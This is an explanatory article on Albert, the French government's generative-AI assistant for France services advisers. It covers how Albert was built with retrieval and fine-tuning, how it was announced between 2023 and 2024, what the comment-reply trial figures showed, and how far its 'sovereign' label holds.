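# Albert, the French state's generative-AI assistant: origins and announcement, 2023–2024

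## What was Albert built to do, and how did it answer a question?

Albert is a generative-AI assistant that the French state began building in 2023 for its own staff. Its first intended users were advisers at France services, a network of local counters where people get help with administrative procedures. An adviser would type in a visitor's question, and Albert would draft an answer from official information and list its sources. The government presented it as a "sovereign" AI, meaning one that the state controls without depending on foreign suppliers, although people dispute how accurate that description is.

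Albert was built by the interministerial digital directorate (DINUM), a department of about 200 people under the Prime Minister that writes the state's digital strategy and directs its execution. In its *Rapport d'activité 2023*, DINUM (2024) credits the work to Datalab, a team it launched in June 2023 to make products from large language models. Datalab is part of Etalab, DINUM's data department.

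On 5 July 2023 DINUM also opened ALLiaNCE, an incubator for AI projects in government. According to DINUM's press release *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), its members included the data-protection authority CNIL and the employment agency Pôle emploi, companies such as Mistral, OVH, Meta and Google, and research bodies such as Inria and the CNRS. They met to work on practical problems administrations faced. In its first six months ALLiaNCE launched six projects and was examining 40 more. DINUM's own engineers developed Albert.

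### The adviser's problem

France services brings several administrations together at one counter, where visitors can ask about taxes, pensions, health cover or finding work. Attal (2024) said in *Transformer l’Etat*, a speech he gave as Prime Minister on 23 April 2024, that its 2,700 sites help with more than 10 million procedures a year and that more than nine in ten French people live within 20 minutes of one. An adviser may be asked about a tax return by one visitor and housing benefit by the next, and cannot be expert in every subject.

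In *IA, impôts, prestations sociales et lutte contre la fraude*, their study of AI in the tax and benefits administrations, senators Rambaud and Vermeillet (2024) thought this made the network an excellent place for a chatbot. They saw it as ideal for the advisers to have a tool that was competent in all the subjects and could add detail as the conversation with the visitor went on.

DINUM's other reason for building Albert was to free public servants' time for higher-value work. It also promised personalised answers, transparent sources and easy access for every administration, so France services was only the first use it had in mind. The two reasons conflict slightly, because an adviser who is out of their depth needs an answer they can trust, and checking it uses up some of the time Albert saves.

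### The engineers' story

Attal said in the same speech that Albert began with Ulrich, an engineer trained in France who had spent nine years in the private sector. Ulrich met DINUM's staff at a public-service forum in April 2023 and wrote the first lines of code two months later. Attal called him, along with eight colleagues, the father of French sovereign AI.

The June date fits DINUM's own record that Datalab started that month. The rest is harder to confirm. DINUM names no Ulrich in its activity report and gives no team size. Its 2023 calendar includes a fair called "Choisir le Service Public" ("Choose public service") on 4 May, which is close to April, but Attal may have meant another event. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024), a paper on summarising parliamentary amendments, lists an Ulrich Tan of DINUM as an author. He is probably Attal's engineer, though neither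 text makes the connection.

The public code is dated later. DINUM publishes models on the sharing site Hugging Face under the name AgentPublic, and an upload to AgentPublic's *albertlight-7b* (2023), an early Albert model, dates from 18 October 2023. The index entry Ecosyste.ms' *etalab-ia/albert* dates a public repository for the surrounding software to 7 February 2024. Teams often work in private before they publish, so neither date counts against June.

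Attal's version also leaves out that DINUM had already decided it wanted the work Ulrich and his colleagues were doing. Its new strategy, published on 9 March 2023, before the April meeting, made better use of the state's data one of four priorities. The reorganisation that followed brought in data scientists.

### Language models, fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model is a program that writes an answer piece by piece, each time predicting what comes next. Engineers train it on very large amounts of text, from which it picks up statistical relations between words. Rambaud and Vermeillet give the example of the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of…". A model will usually complete it with "France", and sometimes with "fashion" or "gastronomy". The probability of a whole answer is the product of many such steps:

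P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) × …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the successive pieces of text. Nothing in that product measures whether the answer is true. A model can therefore produce a fluent sentence with an invented deadline in it, an error that the field calls a hallucination. Engineers can turn down a setting called temperature, which makes the likeliest continuation win more often, but the likeliest continuation can still be wrong.

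A general model also has limited information about French administration, because most of its training text is in English. One remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The tax administration's LLaMandement, for example, is Meta's Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on amendments to the 2023 budget bill and the briefing notes that officials had written on them. It could summarise new amendments in the vocabulary of tax law.

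In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant documents, as a search engine would, and the model writes its answer from them without being retrained. The economics ministry's enterprise directorate, the Direction générale des Entreprises (2024), recommends the technique to companies because it makes information easier to trace and lowers the risk of hallucination compared with a model on its own. It also makes updates easier. When the income limit for a benefit changes, staff replace one document, whereas a model that had learned the old figure in training would need retraining.

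Rambaud and Vermeillet add that fine-tuning and RAG can be combined, and that fine-tuned models usually answer faster but hallucinate more. Albert used both methods. Etalab's *Albert*, the team's own description of its software, covers both the models and a programming interface that queries them with the help of a knowledge base, which it labels RAG. Rambaud and Vermeillet, however, describe Albert only as a fine-tuned model and mention RAG for two other chatbots at the tax administration.

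### From information sheet to answer

In a hypothetical case, a 57-year-old woman tells an adviser that her husband, a retired shop worker, has died. She asks whether she can now receive any of his pension.

The state's legal and administrative information directorate (DILA) writes information sheets for service-public.fr, the official website on rights and procedures. Long before she walks in, Albert's software collects such pages, strips out the web formatting and splits the text into short passages, since a sheet is long and only a paragraph or two may bear on the question. A sheet on survivors' pensions would yield separate passages on the minimum age, the income limit, the amount and the documents to send. Code.gouv.fr's *Codes-sources-de-la-Justice / Albert*, a catalogue entry for the Justice Ministry's copy of the code, lists tools for reading web pages and a text splitter among the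 components.

The software then indexes the passages. The same list contains Elasticsearch, a search engine that works well for matching words, and Qdrant, a database for comparing meanings. For the comparison of meanings, a separate model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts on the same subject get similar vectors. Hugging Face hosts the code of a sibling demonstration for Tchap, the state's messaging service, which scores a question q against a passage p by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

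cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The score is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The demonstration also has a small classifier, named "router" in the code, apparently meant to identify which messages need a document search.

When the adviser types the question, the software turns it into a vector too and fetches the best-scoring passages. The widow has not used the French term for this benefit, *pension de réversion*, and the adviser may not think of it either. A keyword search could therefore miss the right sheet. Searching by meaning has a good chance of connecting "my husband has died" and "his pension" with a passage on survivors' rights.

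Next, a template combines the question and the retrieved passages into one instruction for the language model, and the model drafts a reply. A good draft for the widow would state that she can claim from age 55 if the couple were married and her income is under a limit, and that the basic private-sector scheme pays 54% of her husband's pension. It would also identify the sheet each point comes from.

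In the last step, the adviser reads the draft, opens the source and compares it with what the visitor has explained. This check matters because retrieval can go wrong before the model writes anything. Course notes from the engineering school Télécom SudParis distinguish failures of search, where the right passage isn't found, from failures of context, such as badly cut or irrelevant passages, and failures in the writing itself. Suppose the search had returned the sheet for widows of civil servants, whose scheme pays 50% and has no minimum age or income test. The model could summarise that sheet faithfully, cite it correctly and still mislead the woman at the counter.

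An adviser who knows little about pensions can catch that mistake only by opening the sheet and noticing whom it covers. The design therefore relies heavily on the sources, which let non-experts check answers they could not have written themselves.

### What the training added

Most of Albert's training data came from material the administration already had. Rambaud and Vermeillet report that it included 43,000 question-and-answer items from the website of Services Publics+, a programme in which people describe their experience of a public service and the administration commits to replying. The team added 40,000 questions it had generated from the DILA sheets. The first set seems better suited to teaching the tone of an official reply, and the second to teaching the content of the rules, though the senators do not separate the two effects.

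Guillaume Tell, one of the models behind Albert, had narrower training. It is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *AgentPublic/guillaumetell-7b* (2024), a summary on the hosting service Featherless of the model's technical notice, or model card, lists 3,880 synthetic RAG instructions and 5,000 instructions for conversation with retrieved documents, all drawn from service-public.fr data. That makes 8,880 examples, compared with the senators' figure of 83,000. The two counts probably refer to different models or stages of the work.

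Guillaume Tell's developers used the examples to train it to answer questions on administrative subjects in French, citing the passages it was given. Without such training, a model may ignore a retrieved passage, mix it with imprecise information from its original training, or fail to indicate the source of each statement. Fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to work from sources, while the facts were to come from the sheets.

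To limit the resources this training needed, the team used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. For a large table of numbers W in the model, LoRA trains two much thinner tables, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. The team also used 4-bit quantisation, which reduces memory use by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16.

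According to the Featherless summary, the model "excels" at first-level administrative questions in French, but the summary gives no score. The only testing condition it mentions is a fixed set of five sources per question. AgentPublic's files include a dataset called MCQ-eval, whose name suggests multiple-choice testing, but no results are listed with it. The traceable answers are best read as a design aim, since they don't show how often the model answered advisers' real questions correctly.

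AgentPublic describes a related model that drafted replies to comments on Services Publics+. In one mode, it looked up earlier replies from the same institution and added them to the prompt. The developers expected this to remove most invented links and contact details, which were among the errors that worried them.

### A tool for public servants only

Rambaud and Vermeillet liked the setting but were disappointed by the ambition. They objected that Albert merely complemented what already existed and would not replace staff, reorganise the service or create a new one. People at home could not put questions to it directly or ask it to complete a procedure for them. The senators saw this kind of direct use as the break with the past that assistants like ChatGPT had brought.

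They nonetheless accepted the restriction for the time being because the technology was not mature enough, chiefly due to hallucinations, and DINUM had not yet mastered it well enough to offer the chatbot to the public. They preferred a "co-pilot", with a public servant between the machine and the citizen. Attal presented this arrangement as a goal in itself, saying that AI would take over repetitive tasks and staff would have more time for people. The government has since listed human control and traceability among the principles for DINUM's AI projects, in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

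There is a strong case for having an adviser check Albert's answers when they may decide whether someone applies for a benefit. This is less effective as a way of keeping unchecked answers from the public, because people can consult other chatbots at home, with no adviser to catch the errors. The senators noted that ChatGPT already answered most general questions about French public services satisfactorily.

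Rambaud and Vermeillet's more fundamental complaint was that Albert worked from general information and had no access to individual files. It could give the income limit for a survivor's pension but could not look up the widow's income. The risk of hallucinations does not fully answer this complaint. The senators wanted generative AI to consult a person's file first, then carry out procedures for them, and eventually help the state abolish some forms altogether. The first stage requires secure access to personal data held by several administrations, but the tool need not be opened to the public, since an adviser could remain in charge of it. By the senators' own reasoning, a language model should still not decide the widow's entitlement, because eligibility has a single right answer and conventional, rule-based software is the proper tool for working it out.

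## How was Albert announced between October 2023 and April 2024?

The government promised a tool like Albert months before naming it. In *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle par l'État*, a question to the government published on 12 April 2023, the deputy Philippe Latombe asked how France could obtain a sovereign AI, independent of the American technology giants. Stanislas Guerini, the minister for public transformation and the civil service, replied that he would announce concrete experiments in the coming weeks. They might cover replying to users, simplifying procedures or codifying rules. He also wanted the state to develop its own tools, using French or European free software.

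The weeks became six months.

### October 2023: a trial and an unnamed model

On 5 October 2023 Guerini launched the Services Publics+ experiment. The press release, *Stanislas Guerini expérimente l'intelligence artificielle générative dans les services publics* (Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques, 2023), announced that 1,000 volunteer public servants would use AI to draft replies to the comments people leave online about public services. Staff would check and edit each draft before sending it, and the data would be fully anonymous.

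Albert appears in this release only as an unnamed project. The ministry said state departments had started work on a "sovereign" open-source model, which they would specialise in-house. It also planned to extend the experiment to France services advisers by the end of the year. It did not identify the AI that the 1,000 volunteers were about to use. There were two tools, but a reader could easily have concluded that the state had a single project, running on its own model, which would be used first for online comments and then at France services counters.

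### December 2023: Albert gets a name

Guerini and Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs, attended the fourth meeting of the ALLiaNCE incubator on 12 December. DINUM's press release opened with the first results of the comment trial. It then described Albert, a tool DINUM was developing "in parallel", as sovereign, free and open, and made by and for public servants. Volunteer advisers at France services would get it in the following months. The release gave no test results or budget for Albert and did not name its underlying language model.

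This seems to be the first public use of the name. DINUM's *Rapport d'activité 2023* gives 12 December as the date of Albert's launch, and no earlier announcement using the name has been found. The *albertlight-7b* page on Hugging Face shows an upload on 18 October, but its owner could have kept the page private or renamed it later, so the date does not establish that outsiders could see the name in October. "Launch" is also an overstatement, since the advisers were still waiting for the tool.

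The government presented Albert again on 21 December, with the public services committee. Cedip's *L'Etat et l'IA* (2024), a set of training slides from the ecology and housing ministries, lists a December 2023 article from the trade magazine Acteurs publics whose headline called Albert promising for France services staff.

### How the comment trial worked

The interministerial directorate for public transformation (DITP), which runs Services Publics+, was responsible for the trial. In Acteurs publics' *Les agents publics face à la vague de l'IA* (2024), the journalist Émile Marzolf compares the platform to TripAdvisor, with mostly negative reviews of tax offices, embassies and benefit funds. The DITP began designing the tool in spring 2023 and tested it that summer.

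It added a button to the page where staff already wrote their replies. Clicking it produced a draft, which the public servant could correct, rewrite or ignore. Nothing went online without that person's approval, and each published reply carried a label showing what percentage of it came from AI. Staff could rate the drafts, and users could rate the replies.

The drafts drew on sources including 5,000 information sheets from service-public.fr, 500 from the health insurance forum Ameli and tens of thousands of earlier replies, which helped the tool imitate each service's style. Marlène Faller, who handles user relations at Normandy's pension fund, found the first drafts naive and almost tearful, but six months later she thought they had improved greatly. By her own timing, a reply that used to take her 7 to 10 minutes now took 3 or 4.

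Sonia Haigneré, who does a similar job at the farmers' social insurance fund in Reims, told the magazine that her team had never published a reply written entirely by AI. Before the trial, the team worked from templates. She also said that the comments are anonymous, so even with AI, staff cannot look up the person's file and can offer only general answers.

### The published results

After two months, DINUM reported that AI had helped with half of the replies in the participating services, and that the average response time had fallen from 7 days to 3. Seventy percent of staff felt positive about the tool, and 74 percent of users were satisfied with the reply they received.

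None of these figures is a result for Albert, because staff in the trial did not use it. Albert's task was also harder, because an adviser at a counter needs the right age limit or form, while a reply to a complaint can be courteous and vague.

They are also weak evidence about the tool that staff did use. Neither press release describes a control group of similar offices that answered comments over the same weeks without AI, so nobody can separate the tool's effect from that of other changes. According to Acteurs publics, Guerini had asked for response times below five days, which gave the volunteers a reason to answer faster whether or not they used the tool. Faller's timings also suggest that time saved on writing does not explain the faster replies. Saving a few minutes of writing does not by itself take four days off a reply, because a comment that waits a week spends nearly all of that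 time in a queue. The tool may have shortened the queue by making the replies less unpleasant to write, but the minister's target may also have shortened it.

The figures also changed from one announcement to the next. Grégoire Tirot, a DITP official, gave new ones at a city hall hearing on 26 April 2024, which Ville de Paris' *L'intelligence artificielle et les démarches administratives* (2024) records. The DITP published similar figures in *L'intelligence artificielle au service des usagers et des agents* (2025).

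| | DINUM, December 2023 | Ville de Paris, April 2024 | DITP, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time without AI | 7 days | 19 days | 19 days |
| Average response time with AI | 3 days | 3.2 days | 3 days |
| Staff opinion | 70% positive | 76% find it very useful | 75% find it useful |
| User opinion of replies with AI | 74% satisfied | 68% find them useful | 68% find them useful |
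| User opinion of replies without AI | not given | 57% find them useful | 57% find them useful |

The fall to 3 days is a cut of 57% if the starting point was 7 days and 84% if it was 19. Perhaps the 7 days described the volunteer services just before the trial and the 19 days a wider group, but none of the three accounts explains the difference. The number of participants is also unclear. Tirot spoke of 4,000 staff in 14 networks, while Acteurs publics counted 1,700 users out of nearly 6,000 potential ones. The 4,000 may include staff who had the button but never used it.

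The comparison between 68% and 57% is the most informative result because it separates replies written with AI from those written without it. But staff chose when to use the tool. If they used it for easy comments and wrote the awkward replies by hand, the AI replies would have scored better even if the tool didn't improve them.

### Claude 2 and the senators' doubts

The press releases did not name the supplier. In their Senate report of April 2024, Rambaud and Vermeillet wrote that the trial used Claude 2, a language model from the American company Anthropic. The government had announced the trial alongside its plans for a sovereign model.

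Tirot's limited account at the Ville de Paris hearing is consistent with theirs. He couldn't remember the model's name, or whether it was European or American, but he knew it was not ChatGPT, Mistral or Albert. He added that Albert was not yet ready for this kind of experiment.

Some of the technical details are harder to reconcile. The senators call Claude 2 an open model, but Anthropic never released its parameters. Acteurs publics describes the DITP retraining a large language model on administrative documents, which a customer could not simply do with Claude 2 without access to those parameters. The team may instead have supplied the documents with each request. Or the trial may have used more than one model, since DINUM's engineers published their own model for drafting the same replies.

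Rambaud and Vermeillet also considered the trial less conclusive than the government claimed, because staff had trouble adopting the tool. The government had then decided to spend more time explaining it and had stopped publicising it. The senators give no figures for this. Publicity resumed later the same month, when Tirot presented the trial as a success, and by June the DITP had decided to open the tool to all 18,000 offices in the Services Publics+ network.

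Their objection to the choice of task is stronger. They considered replies to online comments a marginal part of public service, and thought the tool gave staff limited help and users none directly. They understated the workload when they put it at a few dozen comments, since the DITP had counted more than 95,000 by February 2025. But a user with a real problem still got a general answer, and the only change was that it came sooner.

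Marius Bertolucci, a management lecturer at Aix-Marseille University, told Acteurs publics of a man who had written about his pregnant wife's difficulties with the family benefits office and received a reply labelled 88% AI. Bertolucci found its language poor, impersonal and mechanical, and the prospect of more such replies frightening. He didn't think approval by a public servant was enough of a safeguard, because people come to rely on the machine and lose the skill to correct it. He praised DINUM, however, for proceeding cautiously with Albert through small trials.

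### April 2024: Attal presents Albert at Sceaux

On 23 April 2024, after a meeting of ministers on public-sector reform, Attal visited a France services centre in Sceaux, near Paris, and announced that the state had developed a sovereign French AI named Albert and was now putting it at the service of the French people. He suggested that his listeners might not know about the quiet revolution under way in the administration.

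Specialists already knew about Albert when Attal presented it in April 2024. The December press release was four months old, and the Senate had registered Rambaud and Vermeillet's report, which criticised Albert, three weeks earlier. Attal added his backing as Prime Minister, the story of the engineer Ulrich and his colleagues, and much larger claims about sovereignty, but he gave no test results for Albert. At about this time, according to Acteurs publics, advisers were trying it in only about thirty France services centres, in four departments.

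Albert took up a fairly small part of a speech about reforming the state. Attal argued that people had come to doubt whether the state could do its job, and that it would regain their trust through results they noticed. His three ambitions were to use AI in public services, cut bureaucracy, and bring services back to where people live.

AI was supposed to free staff time for human contact and make procedures simpler and faster. A France services centre was a sensible place for the speech because people go there for that contact, but it was also a delicate one. DINUM and the agency that oversees the network had found advisers wary of a digital tool in a scheme meant to make up for the move to online services. The two bodies held workshops and had a designer watch advisers at work before they introduced Albert.

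Much of the simplification Attal announced did not require AI. Researchers would no longer submit meal receipts for work trips, which would eliminate three million documents a year. Towns would no longer have to empty their swimming pools every year. From September, the administration would use tax data to offer school grants to 1.5 million eligible families without an application. Rambaud and Vermeillet wanted AI to eventually eliminate forms altogether, and this last measure would do something similar with ordinary data-sharing.

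### The promise about jobs

Attal said that AI would not replace public servants, who had reason to want that assurance. Senators Rambaud and Vermeillet note that the tax administration lost 30,000 jobs, a quarter of its staff, in fifteen years as it moved its work online. The senators thought the government should openly accept budget savings as one of the aims of AI.

Three days after the speech, Tirot told the Ville de Paris hearing that some public-service occupations could disappear quite quickly. He estimated that AI could replace 90% of an administrative assistant's work, and left open what to do with the time it freed. Attal's promise could still hold, since a government can move people to other duties, but that depended on staffing decisions and the software could not guarantee it.

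In the comment trial, Faller's fund used the time it saved to answer more comments and encourage people to post more. Faller told Acteurs publics that she dreamed of a similar tool for emails, which would let her colleagues concentrate on the telephone.

### The other projects announced that day

Attal's list of examples contained several systems that were separate from Albert:

- **Drafted tax replies.** The tax administration would use AI to prepare answers to the 16 million requests it receives online each year, and an official would approve or change each one. Rambaud and Vermeillet describe this as the administration's own project, under the name E-contact.
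- **LIRIAe.** This system would make a first examination of the 4,000 environmental files, for wind farms or urban developments for instance, that reach the state's regional environment offices each year. Some run to thousands of pages.
- **Aristote.** A team at the engineering school CentraleSupélec launched this tool in late 2023. It makes quizzes and tests from course material, and students were to have it from the start of the next academic year.

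Attal also described software that finds undeclared buildings for the tax office, and automatic subtitles for 3,000 hours of university lectures. He did not attribute any of these to Albert, but they are easy to confuse with it because he moved from "this sovereign AI" to "AI" in general within a few sentences, and also called the tax software and Aristote "sovereign".

### How the press and the minister told it

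Some press reports treated separate government AI projects as one. A report by the broadcaster RFI, republished by Modern Ghana, said tax officials were using Albert for their 16 million queries. It also credited "the AI tool" with transcribing court hearings, detecting forest fires and managing civil servants' careers. Albert was an assistant for counter staff, few of whom had tried it, but English-speaking readers would have thought it was a single French system that could do nearly everything.

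Acteurs publics focused on working conditions. Its headline, as Cedip reproduces it, was that Attal wanted generative AI everywhere to free up staff time. The magazine interpreted the speech as settling the government's position that AI would make services more human without replacing the people who ran them.

Guerini preferred to talk about Albert's reputation abroad, telling the business and technology site JDN in May 2024 that it was attracting great interest within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Union. That is plausible, since Tirot had just come from an OECD meeting where officials from some thirty countries described their difficulties in approaching AI in an organised way, and their governments would naturally be curious about a French example. But such interest doesn't show whether Albert worked. Aurélie Geffard, a France services adviser in Saint-Martin-la-Pallu,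 in western France, was one of the few people who could judge. She told Acteurs publics that the answers were sometimes incomplete, too long or wrong, and that for the moment she and her colleagues used Albert only to help improve it.

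## In what sense was Albert sovereign?

When DINUM named Albert in December 2023, it called the tool "souverain, libre et ouvert" (sovereign, free and open). Attal went much further at Sceaux four months later. He called Albert "100 % souveraine", said France was the first European country to put such an AI to use in its public services, and promised that the state would depend on no one for this policy.

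Neither DINUM nor Attal defined "sovereign". The government's current definition comes from a circular of 5 February 2026 on buying digital technology. DINUM's director, Stéphanie Schaer, quoted it that April to a National Assembly inquiry. The inquiry's chair was Philippe Latombe, the deputy who had asked about sovereign AI in 2023. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026) reports that the circular defines digital sovereignty as a nation's capacity to act autonomously in strategic fields by controlling its dependence on non-European suppliers, from hardware and hosting to software. Schaer said that in practice DINUM looks for immunity from foreign laws that apply across borders and the ability to replace any component.

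The 2026 definition is a weaker standard than Attal's "100 %", which a single foreign part would refute. A state can control a dependence without ending it, for instance by keeping a second supplier ready, so Albert could contain foreign parts and still count as sovereign under the 2026 definition.

### The base models

DINUM fine-tuned open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rather than training a language model from scratch. It did so because, according to *Stanislas Guerini expérimente l'IA générative dans les services publics*, its October 2023 press release on the comment trial, the government expected the best results from adapting generic models to the needs of staff and users. The state also lacked the money to match Meta, which, Rambaud and Vermeillet note, had just ordered 350,000 specialised chips, for an estimated 9 billion dollars, to train its next model.

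| Albert model | Uploaded | Base model | Maker of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Light | 18 October 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta, United States |
| Guillaume Tell | 17 January 2024 | Mistral 7B, through OpenHermes 2.5 | Mistral, France |
| albert-spp-8b | about January 2025 | Llama 3 | Meta, United States |

When DINUM called Albert sovereign on 12 December 2023, the Albert model it had already uploaded was a modified American one. Its engineers may have been privately testing a French base model by then. According to Rambaud and Vermeillet, the project switched from Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, the smallest model from the Paris company Mistral. *Mistral*, an account by the Italian technology firm noze, dates that model to September 2023 and reports that it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most standard tests with about half the parameters. The switch therefore had a technical justification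 as well as a patriotic one.

AgentPublic's *guillaumetell-7b* (2024) dates the first upload of Guillaume Tell to 17 January. Of the Albert models, this one has the best claim to be French, but DINUM's engineers started from OpenHermes 2.5 rather than Mistral's own release. OpenHermes 2.5 is a version of Mistral's model that a developer known as Teknium had trained further to follow instructions. Featherless' *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B* (2023) dates it to 29 October 2023.

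When Teknium's full training set came out at the start of February 2024, Willison (2024) noted in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5* that it contained over a million examples from many sources. Teknium described most of it as text generated by GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, so the French model had learned some of its conversational habits from an American one. Because the full set appeared two weeks after Guillaume Tell, DINUM's engineers probably could not have checked all of it beforehand.

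Later models went back to Meta, which released Llama 3 five days before Attal's speech. AgentPublic's page includes a Llama 3 version of Guillaume Tell, and AgentPublic's *albert-spp-8b* carries a Llama 3 tag. Nor had the team dropped Llama 2 entirely. It edited AgentPublic's page for Albert Light in about April 2024, the month of the speech, and in 2025 AgentPublic still listed that model as current, next to Guillaume Tell. (The list gives its base as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, although the model's own name ends in "7b".)

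The return to a Meta model was a retreat from Attal's position that France should not depend on foreign technologies. By Schaer's standard it is rather encouraging, because the team showed in little over a year that it could replace the base model, the most important component of a tool like Albert.

### How much of the model the state made

The fine-tuning data was the most clearly French layer, since it came from the state's own information sheets and questions. The training itself changed little of the model. The script that DINUM's team published on Hugging Face starts from "mistral-hermes-2.5" and uses LoRA to add thin tables, 64 numbers wide, to two parts of each of Mistral 7B's 32 layers. One part is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and the other of 4,096 by 1,024, so the number of parameters the state trained was:

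32 × [64 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 64 × (4,096 + 1,024)] ≈ 27 million

That is about 0.4% of the model's 7.2 billion parameters. Such a small adjustment can still change a model's behaviour considerably, for example by making it cite its sources. But Guillaume Tell's command of French and its general knowledge came almost entirely from earlier training by companies and individuals.

### What downloading a model gives the state

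An organisation that uses ChatGPT sends each question to the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change the model, raise the price or end the service. Schaer called the last of these the "kill switch" risk when discussing cloud-based office software. A downloaded model avoids that risk. If Mistral had closed in 2024, Guillaume Tell would have kept working from the state's own copy. The model would also have stayed the same, so test results from March would still have applied in June.

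Being able to inspect the model is a more limited benefit. Engineers can open the model's files, run as many tests as they like and retrain it, but they cannot tell from its billions of numbers what it has learned or why it gives a particular answer. Rambaud and Vermeillet describe the layers between question and answer as black boxes, and this applies to open-weight models too.

Downloading a model also gives no say over its original training. Mistral and Meta chose the training texts, and neither has published them. The government itself was concerned about the balance of languages. In a December 2023 press release, DINUM put French at less than 0.2% of the average model's training data and announced support for Villers-Cotterêts, a store of French-language texts that would raise the share. Fine-tuning on administrative sheets could not make up for so little French in the original training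 data.

The right to use one model also does not include a right to use its successors. In September 2024 Meta withheld the licence for its image-reading Llama 3.2 models from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Albert did not need those models, but a state that builds on another party's releases has to take such decisions into account.

To run a model locally, the state also needs a machine that can hold it. The memory required is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. With two bytes per parameter, the usual format, the senators' figure of 7.3 billion gives:

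7.3 billion × 2 bytes = 14.6 billion bytes, or about 15 GB

The three weight files in AgentPublic's *guillaumetell-7b* total about 14.5 GB, so a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory can hold the model and still have room for the question and the retrieved passages. A model with 70 billion parameters would take 140 GB and need at least two of the most expensive chips then on sale. A small team with a few state servers therefore had a strong reason to choose a small model, whatever country it came from.

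### "Free and open"

Guillaume Tell has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, even commercially. At least one outsider, solidrust, did so with *AgentPublic/guillaumetell-7b AWQ*, a compressed copy for smaller machines. DINUM's software is similarly open. Other administrations reach Albert's models through a programming interface later named *OpenGateLLM* (Etalab, 2024), which has an MIT licence and a public repository dating from July 2024.

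Albert Light and albert-spp-8b are derived from Llama. AgentPublic labels them "Apache 2.0" as well, but Meta releases Llama under its own terms, which forbid certain uses and require very large companies to ask for permission. A team that modifies Llama cannot remove those terms by choosing another label. The files of albert-spp-8b include a separate licence and a use policy, which suggests that Meta's conditions came with the model. These conditions would not have hindered an adviser in a France services centre, but they make "libre" a much less accurate description of Albert Light than of Guillaume Tell.

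Because Guillaume Tell is open, a company in Texas may download it on the same terms as a French ministry. Sovereignty here means that the state is free to use the model without asking anyone's permission, which is valuable but is not the exclusive national ownership that "French AI" might suggest.

### Servers, chips and people

Albert's best claim to sovereignty is its hosting. Rambaud and Vermeillet report that it ran on the state's own servers, not in a private cloud. This matters partly because French public servers are outside the reach of the American Cloud Act of 2018. Emmanuel Marcovitch of the Court of Auditors, which examines public spending, told the same National Assembly inquiry in March 2026 that the law lets a judge in a criminal case require a provider located in the United States to hand over data even when it is stored abroad (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 4*, 2026).

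DINUM later added private capacity. By 2026, Schaer said, its shared AI services relied on Mistral and, for computing power, on Outscale, a subsidiary of the French company Dassault Systèmes. The state then depended on more companies, but they were subject to French courts. Outscale holds SecNumCloud, the national cybersecurity agency's label for secure hosts, which the state uses to protect sensitive data from foreign law. ActuIA reports that DINUM also required SecNumCloud hosting when it invited companies to offer AI tools for the technical base of Albert's interface.

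The chips are not French or European. DINUM's training script checks for CUDA, the software that runs programs on processors from the American company Nvidia. Rambaud and Vermeillet put Nvidia's share of the market at 80% and the price of its H100 chip at 40,000 dollars. Marcovitch told the inquiry that neither France nor Europe had sovereignty in hardware. Processors already in state servers keep working whatever Nvidia decides, so the dependence matters mainly when the state wants more of them. It still refutes the "100 %" claim and the promise to depend on no one.

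The senators found that Etalab had about thirty staff, four of whom worked specifically on AI. The rest of Attal's nine engineers may have built the surrounding software or worked elsewhere in DINUM. Whether the team numbered four or nine, the state could have lost much of its understanding of its own tool if a few people had resigned. Open code helps successors, but the state still has to employ people who can read it, and Rambaud and Vermeillet warn that specialists become harder to keep as the gap with private salaries widens.

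### The senators' objection

Rambaud and Vermeillet argued that "sovereignty at all costs" could be counterproductive. They would still rule out closed models for sensitive data such as tax files, and thought it unacceptable to hand critical systems to a foreign cloud. But Albert handled neither, they said. It answered simple questions from information sheets that anyone can read online. For this, they argued, DINUM had chosen in the name of sovereignty an old and weak model that needed complicated and costly fine-tuning, when GPT-4 or Mistral's larger model, Mistral Large, gave far better answers without any.

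The senators' best evidence came from another government project, the tax administration's LLaMandement. It worked well, but they judged that a large recent model without special training summarised amendments better than this small fine-tuned one, and sometimes much better.

Parts of the complaint are overstated. Mistral 7B was only about six months old when the Senate registered the report. The fine-tuning is unlikely to have required much computing, since DINUM's script runs on a single graphics processor, although preparing the examples took staff time. Mistral had not released the weights of Mistral Large, so the state would have had to use that model on a supplier's terms. Both models were French, so the choice between them was between control and quality.

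The senators also did not address what advisers type into Albert. The sheet on survivors' pensions is public, but an adviser with someone waiting at the counter may well type in a widow's age, income and bereavement, which are not. Advisers can learn to leave such details out, but it is safer to run the tool where a lapse does no harm. DINUM also meant Albert for every administration, including those with confidential files, so it had reason to learn to run a model itself on an easy case first.

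None of this addresses the point about quality. Larger models generally gave better answers, and DINUM published no comparison on advisers' real questions to show that the gap was small for this job. The senators did not run one either.

Schaer's 2026 evidence covered the state's technology as a whole and did not mention Albert. Besides the kill switch and foreign law, she raised the price of software licences, asking what would happen if a supplier multiplied it by two, three or even five, as had happened recently. Marcovitch gave the example of Broadcom's purchase of VMware, whose software many data centres use. Afterwards, some customers' licence prices rose up to sevenfold, and the state's financial computing agency paid 35% more. These arguments apply to public data as much as to secret data, because if a network of 2,700 counters comes to rely on a tool, it must stay available and affordable.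 They answer the part of the senators' objection that treats sovereignty as a matter of confidentiality alone.

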